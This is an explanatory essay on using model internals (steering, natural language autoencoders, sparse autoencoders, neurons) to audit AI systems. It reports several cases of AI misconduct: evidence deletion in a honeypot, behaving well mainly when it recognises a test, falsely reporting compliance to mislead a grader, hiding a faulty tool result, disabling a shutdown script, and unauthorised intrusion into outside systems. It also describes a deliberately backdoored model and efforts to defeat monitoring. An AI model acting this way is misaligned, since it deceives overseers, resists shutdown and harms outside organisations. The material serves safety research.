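Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* gives an example in which the model plays an AI assistant that has been leaking a company's techniques to students. A compliance scan is about to uncover the leak, but the assistant can delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a log. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete anything. When the researchers suppressed the testing direction, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Its normal answer had not mentioned a test, so the effect of the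 edit suggests that an unstated suspicion that it was being tested contributed to the refusal.

The size of the effect depended heavily on the test. On the honeypots, suppressing some directions increased the rate of misaligned actions, but never above the roughly 11% that the older Claude Sonnet 4 showed without steering. In a test of whether the model would sabotage research, Sonnet 4.5 said on all 50 prompts that it was in an evaluation, and it never misbehaved. With suppression, it misbehaved on one or a few of the 50, while Sonnet 4 misbehaved on more than 40%. A change that small could be noise. If three prompts changed, chance alone would make all three change in the same direction a quarter of the time. In a test about financial crimes, the model mentioned an evaluation in only 10% of cases and never misbehaved, with or without suppression.

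Stronger evidence came from automated audits, in which another model sets up a scenario and has a long exchange with the model being tested. Suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and the largest increases far exceeded those from suppressing random features by the same amount. In one audit, Sonnet 4.5 refused to train a model on user data marked "do not use", but with the feature suppressed, it used the data while acknowledging that this violated the policy. The overall increase in concerning behaviour came from the model going along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios, not from pursuing harmful goals of its own. None of the edits made Sonnet 4.5 behave worse overall than Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1.

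### Why the suppressed model is an imperfect stand-in

Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests, so its near-perfect scores probably overstate how well it behaves when it sees no sign that it is being tested. But test recognition doesn't seem to explain the whole improvement over earlier models. When the researchers suppressed it in an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, misaligned actions rose much more than in the final model, sometimes above Sonnet 4's rate. Later training evidently also improved the model in ways that don't depend on recognising tests.

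In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, the blogger thezvi reaches a similar conclusion from the test results alone. The model also improved in situations that could easily arise in real use, where it lacked the context to know it was being tested.

The researchers also checked whether the features matter when nobody edits them. They had the earlier snapshot answer each of 100 honeypot prompts ten times, because the final model mentioned tests too often for the comparison to work. Among answers that did not mention a test, the features' activity distinguished good behaviour from bad better than chance, but only weakly. The features therefore explain a small part of why the model behaved well in some answers and badly in others.

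The suppressed model's rate of misbehaviour could be lower than the rate in real use if the model still recognises the test through representations that the researchers did not suppress. It could be higher if the edit itself damages the model. In the file-deletion example, the model deleted the evidence without any of the reasoning that usually accompanies its misbehaviour. Anthropic suggests that the edit may have put the model in a state where it takes every available action, or may have impaired its reasoning.

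A direction may also represent concepts other than the one it is labelled with. Suppose test recognition lies along (1, 0) and ethical concern along (0, 1), and the researchers' direction is (0.8, 0.6). Subtracting five times this direction reduces recognition by 4, but it also reduces ethical concern by 3. Misbehaviour could then increase because ethical concern fell, even if recognising a test had no effect on behaviour. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, because the contrasting sentences did not mention good or bad behaviour and the SAE features did not seem to encode ethics, but it could not rule this out.

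Along with test recognition, suppressing a feature for suspicious content may also remove caution that the model needs in real use, such as suspicion of a forged email. This could make the model more gullible than it would be in any real deployment.

Anthropic points out that recognising a test could simply remind Sonnet 4.5 of its ethical principles, so the experiment also does not show that the model behaves well in order to pass.

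### Unspoken recognition in Claude Opus 4.6

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn activations into text. In one Anthropic test, the model learns that it will be replaced and that the engineer responsible is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail the engineer and its reasoning never mentioned a test, but the NLA's descriptions of its activations included the thought that the scenario felt constructed to manipulate it.

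Nobody can observe what a model believes, so there is no correct answer to compare with this description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead checked whether the NLA's results changed when the model's belief should have changed. They ran the NLA on 50 randomly chosen tokens from each response and counted the response as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions indicated an evaluation. They then made three comparisons:

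- **Tests and real use.** Among 50 records of Anthropic staff using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, two counted as test-aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test.
- **Steering.** Steering towards test recognition increased the measured rate in all six evaluations that the researchers tried, and steering away from it decreased the rate.
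- **Realism.** Rewriting prompts to resemble real requests lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations, though several of the differences were within the margin of error.

These results support using NLAs to compare one test with another. They don't show that a rate of 20% means the model is 20% confident it is being tested, partly because the rate depends on how many tokens the researchers sample from each response. With a sample of 50 tokens, if one description in 1,000 wrongly indicated a test, about 5% of responses would count as test-aware by mistake. If a real suspicion showed up in only 1% of a response's tokens, the same size of sample would miss it about 60% of the time.

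Such a miss happened in the blackmail test, where the NLA detected less awareness than the model openly stated. The model stated its suspicion in a small part of a very long response, and the NLA's descriptions of even the tokens next to it did not mention a test.

### Tracing strange behaviour to its cause

The audit of Opus 4.6 also produced diagnoses that researchers could check more directly. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a distressed user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions had referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. In five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language, the descriptions referred to that language well before the switch and hardly ever to other foreign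 languages.

The model seemed fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker, so the researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples.

Another diagnosis concerned possible dishonesty by Opus 4.6. The researchers asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned a different number. According to the NLA's descriptions, it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

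They checked this account with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to an output. The graph confirmed that the model had calculated its answer early and that this answer influenced the output more than the tool's did. It gives less support to the claim that the model had not planned to deceive. The lack of earlier references to deception in the NLA descriptions is only weak evidence for that claim, because the descriptions leave things out.

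### How much weight internals carried for Claude Mythos Preview

The 2026 audit of Claude Mythos Preview found an example of apparent deception. The model was told to complete a training task without using macros. It used one anyway and included a variable in its code stating that it had not. The false statement was visible in the output, but the NLA's descriptions also suggested a motive. They mentioned a grader and described the variable as a way to mislead it, reasoning that did not appear in the model's written output.

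In its April 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that the risk from misaligned actions by Mythos Preview was very low, but higher than for earlier models. Evidence from the model's internals played a supporting role in this conclusion. To address the worry that the model behaved well only because it recognised tests, Anthropic relied mainly on records of real use inside the company, where there was no test to recognise, and secondarily on suppression experiments like those on Sonnet 4.5. Suppression modestly increased misuse and cooperation with harmful system prompts, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.

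Anthropic judged that these two kinds of evidence made it unlikely that test recognition had undermined its conclusions. Each is meant to cover a weakness in the other. Ordinary work seldom includes extreme or hostile situations, so Anthropic used audits to examine those and suppression to check that the audits were not misleading. But it had no direct evidence that suppression would expose a model that misbehaves only when it believes a situation is real. It also did not use suppression in its most realistic audits, which gave the model real tools and sometimes copies of Anthropic's own code.

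The report therefore gives internal evidence less weight than the NLA findings alone might suggest. Anthropic had moderate confidence that Mythos Preview had no unknown dangerous tendencies, based on alignment audits, monitoring of training, tests of the model's ability to keep secrets, and real use. Anthropic called its interpretability work on recent models limited but found the results reassuring.

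An exercise with a deliberately flawed model suggests that this caution was sensible. Researchers trained the model to insert bugs into code only when it had already used the same memory file in several sessions. Anthropic's alignment audit missed the flaw, although audits had caught the misaligned models in three earlier exercises. The company's usage monitoring did detect the harmful behaviour. Methods that examine a model's internals might not have helped the audit, since the activations may contain no sign of a behaviour that the audit never triggers.

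Anthropic also tried to keep its internal checks independent of training, and reports that it did not train Mythos Preview against any monitor that uses activations. However, a technical error gave the code that assigns rewards access to the model's chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. Anthropic does not know whether this changed how the model reasons. For this model, activations may therefore be more reliable evidence than written reasoning, though the error could have affected both.

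Developers may need such evidence more with later models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions evaluations much more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations of evaluations and real use are largely distinguishable. So far, this has had modest effects on its behaviour.

### What Claude Mythos 5 believed during a security incident

The same questions about belief arise after an incident. In 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems.

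Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the internet access in these cases to a misconfigured test environment. It also covers a separate incident during AISI's testing, in which Claude Mythos 5 had internet access by design and took unauthorised actions. In all four incidents, the models were deliberately run without their usual safeguards against cyberattacks.

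In its alignment assessment of the incidents, Anthropic is most concerned about one in which Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload malicious software to a public repository. The model repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic identifies two problems in the incidents: disregarding or misinterpreting such evidence, and recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

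The model's actions and written reasoning are enough to identify these problems, but they cannot show whether it sincerely believed what it wrote. Here are three explanations that would fit the same record, with the internal evidence that could help to separate them:

| Explanation | Expected internal evidence | What developers would need to fix |
|---|---|---|
| It believed that the internet was simulated | The activations indicate a simulation when it decides to act | How it weighs evidence about its situation |
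| It knew that the internet was real and wrote otherwise | The activations indicate real systems while the text describes a simulation | Its honesty, including in its reasoning |
| It would have acted either way | Steering it towards either belief makes no difference | Its respect for limits on how it does a task |

Investigators could run the steering experiment by restarting the model from the same point in a sealed copy of the environment. If the model stopped its attack when steered towards believing that the systems were real, its belief about whether they were real probably contributed to the attack. However, as in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, the model might also have stopped because steering made it more cautious in general.

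Mythos 5 really was in an evaluation, but it was wrong about whether its actions would affect anyone outside the evaluation. A general measure of test recognition would therefore be little help to investigators. They would need a measure that distinguishes tests with real consequences from tests without them.

Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it recognised an artificial scenario, but in this incident Mythos 5, if its reasoning is sincere, did harm because it thought its surroundings were artificial. Developers therefore can't assume that removing test recognition always makes behaviour worse, or that a model always behaves better in tests than in real use.

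### Interpretation as a form of evaluation

Lee and colleagues argue that an interpretation can itself be an evaluation of a model, provided that it meets scientific standards. They set out three criteria and connect each to a use:

- **Falsifiable:** an experiment could prove the claim wrong. Developers need this to find and repair the cause of a known failure.
- **Reproducible:** researchers find the same mechanism again in repeated runs, and it still holds when the inputs change. This is necessary for detecting faulty reasoning behind an output that looks acceptable.
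- **Predictive:** the claim specifies what the model will do in new conditions. Developers could use such claims to design tests for failures that nobody has seen yet.

Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods on whether they are reproducible, falsifiable and predictive, and conclude that none meets all three criteria. They consider probing reproducible, but only possibly falsifiable and predictive. SAEs are not reproducible because their features depend on their training data. In one study, researchers found a feature for refusing requests in chat data, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text. Attention patterns meet none of the criteria. Concept bottleneck models, which base their outputs on concepts that experts have labelled, are falsifiable but not predictive.

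The criteria can also be applied to individual findings, and Anthropic's diagnoses do not all fare equally well:

| Finding | Could it have failed? | Did it hold up more widely? | Did it predict anything new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 behaves well partly because it recognises tests | Yes, if suppression had done no more than random edits | On some tests but not others | Not for real use |
| Opus 4.6 recognises some tests without saying so | Yes, if steering had moved the measure the wrong way | In many evaluations | The direction of changes, but not their size |
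| Opus 4.6 had its own answer before it used the tool | Yes, if the attribution graph had disagreed | A second method agreed on the same example | No |
| Faulty data caused the language switching | Yes, if the data had contained no such examples | Five transcripts in five languages | The mismatched training examples |

The language-switching diagnosis is the strongest because it led researchers to a specific prediction that they could check outside the model. Finding the faulty training examples makes the explanation very plausible, but retraining the model without them would show whether they caused the behaviour.

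A claim about what a model believes has no equivalent of those training examples, but developers could still use the suppression experiments to predict behaviour. The results for Sonnet 4.5 suggest that it would comply with harmful instructions more often in real use than in similar tests. A developer could record the expected difference before release and compare it with real conversations afterwards, as OpenAI did with its forecasts from replayed conversations. Repeating this for several models would show how closely a suppressed model's behaviour matches that of a deployed one.

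### Checking the findings from outside

Anthropic recommends making white-box audits a standard part of safety evaluation before release. In all of these cases, however, the internal evidence comes from the company that built the model. The access an outsider would need depends on which claim they want to check:

| Check | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Make test prompts more realistic and compare the model's behaviour | Ordinary use of the model |
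| Measure unspoken test recognition | The model's activations, and a probe or NLA made for that model |
| Suppress test recognition | The ability to edit activations while the model runs |
| Find out when test recognition grew during training | Earlier snapshots of the model |
| Confirm the cause of the language switching | The training data |

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code and NLAs for several open models, along with a website for trying them. Outsiders can use these to study how reliable the method is, including how often it invents details. They cannot use them to check the findings about Opus 4.6, because they would need an NLA made for Opus 4.6 and access to its activations.

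Reviewers can also examine a developer's reasoning without running experiments. Anthropic redacted parts of the public version of its Mythos Preview risk report, but gave its technical staff the full text and said some external reviewers would receive it too. It asks reviewers to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate. An employee of METR, which evaluates AI models, also spent three weeks trying to defeat the company's monitoring and found several new weaknesses. The monitors were language models that read text, so the exercise did not test the interpretability findings.

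Reviewers could check those findings without obtaining the weights by asking the developer to run experiments and return the model's answers. The reviewers would need to choose the prompts, directions and random controls themselves, and to see every result. The effect of suppression in Sonnet 4.5 ranged from nothing to a clear increase in misbehaviour, depending on the direction and the test, so a developer that chose both could make the effect look large or absent.

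## How complete the understanding has to be

Anthropic's researchers understood only a small part of Claude Sonnet 4.5 when they suppressed its recognition that it was being tested, yet the results changed how far they trusted its test scores. Interpretability researchers disagree about how much such partial understanding can achieve. Some expect a few well-tested measurements to be enough for prediction and control. Others want to understand nearly all of a model's parts, because a harmful behaviour could depend on one that nobody has examined.

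### Features as a "test set for safety"

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They found features for deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and security flaws in code, and showed that changing these features changed the model's answers. They hoped that interpretability could become a "test set for safety", which would show whether a model that seems safe in training will also be safe in deployment.

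An ordinary test set can't show this if the deployed model receives inputs that the developers never thought of. Features might show it if they keep their meaning on those inputs. Templeton and colleagues therefore require the analysis to hold on data unlike the data it came from.

Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs only on text but, encouragingly, the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to pictures of the bridge. Other features responded both to concrete cases, such as code with a security flaw, and to abstract discussion of the same subject. But a feature that reliably tracks a subject may still not predict behaviour. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

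### Where the features fell short

On a typical token, fewer than 300 features were active, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. As much as 35% therefore remained unexplained. Larger dictionaries also contained many dead features, which never responded in a sample of 10 million tokens:

| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Working features |
|---|---|---|
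| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

Templeton and colleagues found that making the dictionary eight times larger gave only about four times as many working features. They expected better training to reduce the share of features that didn't work, but they called their set of features incomplete and had no rigorous way to test whether the features captured the model's own computation.

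An SAE with a small reconstruction error can also leave out something important. Suppose an activation is (8, 1) and the SAE rebuilds it as (8, 0). The squared error is 1, less than 2% of the activation's squared length of 65. If the second entry signals to later layers that a backdoor's trigger is present, an auditor can't learn this from the SAE's features.

Two dictionaries for the same model may also differ. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that SAEs can learn different features when only their random starting weights change. An auditor who finds no feature for deception therefore can't tell whether the model lacks the concept or the dictionary does. Suppose each dictionary has a 60% chance of containing such a feature. One search would miss it 40% of the time, and searches of three independent dictionaries would all miss it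 about 6% of the time.

Dictionaries trained on the same text would probably miss some of the same concepts. The choice of text also matters. For example, the refusal feature did not carry over from chat data to web text.

The most direct test of the 2024 condition is to build a detector from SAE features and evaluate it on shifted data. A probe restricted to a few interpretable features should have fewer chances to pick up accidental correlations than an ordinary linear probe. Researchers at Google DeepMind therefore predicted that SAE probes would generalise better out of distribution. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that this prediction was mostly false. SAEs also gave poor results on unlearning.

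SAEs have done better elsewhere, including in some experiments on concept ablation fine-tuning and in OpenAI's discovery of the toxic persona feature. Google DeepMind still considers them powerful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for. If researchers already know what they want to study, the team recommends collecting examples of it instead.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme

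Google DeepMind's interpretability team had been trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, by recovering the algorithms encoded in their weights. In December 2025, it announced that it had given up this aim in favour of "pragmatic interpretability". Neel Nanda, who leads the team, now thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him.

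The team gives several reasons. SAEs still make large errors, with no sign that these will go away. When researchers ablate one component of a network, others can compensate, which makes it hard to tell what the first one did. Li and colleagues suspected backup mechanisms of this kind in their parentheses models. Current AI agents also write long chains of thought and call tools, so even a perfect account of how an agent chose one token would leave much of its behaviour unexplained.

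A pragmatic project starts from a safety problem, such as models that behave differently when they recognise a test. The researchers then choose a proxy task, a measurable version of the problem in an existing model. They try the simplest methods first and develop a complicated one only if those fail.

In one project, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer and learned that it would be shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the researchers read its chain of thought and concluded that two conflicting instructions had confused it. They predicted that a clearer instruction would fix the problem. When they told the model that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

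This explanation is good by the standards of prediction and control, and it required no access to activations. But it depended on a chain of thought that revealed the confusion. The fix also worked in one situation, which doesn't show how Gemini would treat a shutdown instruction in a very different task.

Google DeepMind's main example is Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5. The Google DeepMind team was impressed that, despite years of research on SAEs, a steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts worked best. By its account, the tests had shown no misalignment, steering revealed a rate of about 8%, and interpretability researchers had therefore repaired a broken evaluation. The evidence doesn't fully support this account, because steering itself may have caused some of the misbehaviour, and nobody knows whether the rate in real use is closer to 8% or to zero. Google DeepMind acknowledges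 that separating the intended effect of steering from its side effects is a central difficulty.

Some researchers worry that the pragmatic programme will discourage research aimed at understanding. One commenter on the announcement argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be useful for, least of all on a ten-year schedule. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes the related complaint that interpretability takes the extra work of studying a model's internals but has to compete with black-box methods that don't. Researchers will then keep whichever methods score well, whether or not they help anyone understand the model.

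The team accepts that undirected science may produce the largest breakthroughs and that some researchers should pursue it, though its members disagree about how many. They say they would welcome a complex method from full reverse-engineering if it verifiably worked on an important task. Their dispute with the older programme is mainly about evidence. They want to judge the programme by what it lets people do, and they don't count a lower reconstruction error as progress.

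This standard works only if the tasks are good. A lie detector that recognised only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. Researchers have few trustworthy examples of strategic deception to build a better benchmark from. When the available tasks are this limited, Google DeepMind usually recommends waiting for more capable models. That may be efficient, but it postpones work on some of the most dangerous behaviour until models are more capable of it.

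### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change over the following year. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to understand models fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. It has since moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies how models think and generalise at levels of abstraction other than individual components.

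Lindsey's reasons come more from recent models than from disappointment with the old programme. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so methods that rely on reading its text may miss more of what it is doing. The shutdown investigation might have gone differently with such a model. Developers also have more incidents to explain, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Explaining them often depends on knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

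The team therefore concentrates on detecting misalignment that isn't stated in a model's output and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also wants to predict how training will affect a model's alignment. Partial understanding could be enough for all three. For example, to find out why Opus 4.6 answered in Russian, an investigator needs to find the faulty training examples but doesn't need to explain most of the network.

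Lindsey and Google DeepMind differ somewhat on method. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, he finds measurable tasks useful for checking a final result but not especially helpful during the research. His team often starts with a strange behaviour and tries many tools until the behaviour makes sense.

### The case for readable neurons

Both teams had moved away from explaining whole networks partly because neurons, the natural units to study, seemed unreadable. Early studies found neurons in the MLP layers that responded to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores them along overlapping directions, so each neuron helps represent many concepts. If this is right, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study the network, and SAEs are an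 attempt to do so.

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that the field misread this evidence, some of which he helped produce. A famous neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata looked at the pictures again and concluded that it detects V shapes. He thinks most other apparent mixtures come from neurons that branch out as they learn. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

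In his preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately, as two "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

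thezvi points out that the jump from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison. A closer one uses GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 2023 figure. Cammarata now reckons that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. With a sample of that size, the margin of error is only about four percentage points. The larger uncertainty is what counts as one meaning, and Cammarata himself says that his percentages depend on this and on whether he includes weak activations.

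If he is broadly right, neurons have an important advantage over SAE features. They are part of the model, so researchers who use different random seeds will still be looking at the same neurons. Those researchers may describe the neurons differently, though, and earlier researchers found that explanations of a neuron could change with the dataset.

A second line of evidence comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme. An MLP neuron affects the rest of the network by adding a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. The paper therefore examines what a neuron adds as well as what makes it respond. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the model more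 likely to write "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist.

In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Its output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

The "John" neuron also shows why an interpretable part of a model may be a poor means of controlling it. Suppressing this neuron to make the model less helpful with password cracking might also affect its answers about the Bible. The model distinguishes the two subjects elsewhere in the network, so controlling one without the other would involve more than this neuron.

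In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than searches for keywords or similar text. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and neurons also helped auditors find hidden behaviour. These results make neurons a reasonable first choice when no labels are available, but they don't yet justify replacing an ordinary probe for detection.

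### How many neurons an explanation needs

Even if every neuron had a short description, someone would still have to work out which ones mattered. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) call neurons sparse, concisely describable and predictable. They tested sparsity on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLP networks, or "experts". When they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts (about 7.8%) and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

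inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The table covers the four families of dense models, which use the whole network for every token:

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
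| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number rose twentyfold. The figure for the model that Goodfire tested also looks less favourable when it includes the one expert that Tigges and colleagues left untouched, which processes every token. When inneratom-ai counted that expert, it found that the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons.

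These are the numbers needed to preserve the model's predictions in general, and a particular behaviour may depend on far fewer. Cammarata also expects AI agents to do most of the reading, and each explained neuron to make its neighbours easier to explain. But if 2–4% of the neurons in use were still not understood, that would be about 5,700 to 11,400 neurons on every token in the largest Gemma 3 model.

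Average loss is also a weak guide to rare behaviour. Suppose a model's average loss is 2, so a 2.9% rise adds 0.058. If removing the less active neurons ruined its predictions on one token in 10,000, adding 5 to the loss there, the average would rise by only 0.0005. A backdoor or an unusual refusal could disappear without noticeably changing the average. Neurons that seem dispensable on ordinary text may matter on the inputs a safety test is meant to cover.

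### From a description to a prediction

Nanda called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and several of its examples still look like mixtures to him. He also doubts that descriptions of neurons can guarantee a complete understanding. A neuron for pointed objects and one for socks could together form part of a plan to seize power, and neither description would reveal it.

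In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's research but returns to the field's original purpose. Elhage and colleagues wanted to reverse-engineer transformers partly to anticipate problems before anyone encountered them in use. A description that fits how a neuron responds to familiar text doesn't yet make that possible.

Researchers also risk finding a theme after the fact. In an invented example from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, a neuron responds to red sports cars, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, which seem unrelated until someone notices that Italy produces all of them. A determined reader could find a common theme in many lists. To show that "made in Italy" is more than a clever guess, researchers would have to use it to predict the neuron's response to new examples.

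They can treat an interpretation as a hypothesis and test it under controlled shifts, which change one factor while keeping the others as similar as possible. For the InceptionV1 neuron, a cat with pointed ears can't separate the two descriptions, but the other two pictures in this table can:

| Picture | If the neuron detects cats and cars | If it detects V shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Cat with pointed ears | Responds | Responds |
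| V-shaped flame | Does not respond | Responds |
| Curled-up cat with its ears hidden | Responds | Does not respond |

Cammarata reports that the neuron responds to V-shaped flames and that rounded shapes reduce its activation, which favours his description. Tigges and colleagues similarly tested their descriptions of language-model neurons by using them to simulate activations and write new inputs.

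Predicting a neuron's response is only the first step. A hypothesis about generalisation also has to predict what the model will do. If a developer thinks that certain neurons make a model respect warnings only when someone is checking, she should be able to write two versions of a task that differ only in whether anyone is checking, and predict in which one the model will ignore the warning. She should then be able to change the neurons and predict the opposite result. An interpretation that passes both tests is useful even if most of the network remains unexplained. More detail about individual neurons won't fix an interpretation that fails them.

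Biderman and colleagues agree that predictions matter most, but they want researchers to forecast a model's properties before or during training. Researchers would then redirect training that is going wrong, and eventually design training that reliably produces the intended properties. Biderman and colleagues complain that most interpretability research describes one finished model, often without checking whether the same mechanism appears in models of other sizes or from other training runs. Cammarata partly addressed this in his vision experiments. He retrained InceptionV1, watched its neurons develop, and trained an improved design across a 300-fold range of sizes.

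### What would count as success

The different programmes would accept different evidence:

| Programme | Evidence of success | Does it need an account of the whole network? |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's pragmatic research | A method works on a task that tracks a real safety problem, and simpler methods don't | No |
| Anthropic's new priorities | Activations expose misbehaviour that the text hides, or identify its cause | No |
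| Cammarata's study of neurons | Explanations of neurons and circuits survive experiments and fit together across the network | Eventually, as far as possible |
| Biderman and colleagues' science of training | Forecasts made before or during training come true, and a theory explains why | It needs a theory of how training works |

A method could meet Google DeepMind's standard but not that of Biderman and colleagues, who point out that someone can predict a property by fitting a curve to past training runs without understanding what drives it. A developer deciding whether to release a model might be satisfied with the curve. Relying on it becomes risky when she trains a new kind of model, because without an explanation she can't tell whether the old pattern still applies.

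How much understanding a developer needs also depends on what she wants to claim. One good experiment can show that a direction contributes to a model's dishonesty. To claim that nothing in the model would make it dishonest in any situation, she would have to account for everything that could. The unexplained third of an SAE's input and the last few per cent of neurons matter much more for this second claim. Even a correct description of every neuron would not be enough, because she would also need to know how the neurons combine on untested inputs. Most release decisions require a claim between these two, since developers have to show that a risk is low and can also rely on monitoring and other safeguards.

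A contest could settle part of the disagreement between Goodfire's programme and its pragmatic critics. One team would have neuron descriptions, a second would have simple probes and steering, and a third would have only the model's outputs. Each would predict how the same model behaves on several kinds of shifted input, and record its predictions before seeing any results. inneratom-ai already plans to study how accurately people or models can label neurons, to check Cammarata's figure of 90%. If the labels proved accurate but the first team predicted no better than the others, developers would have no reason to prefer neuron descriptions for prediction, even though neurons were readable.
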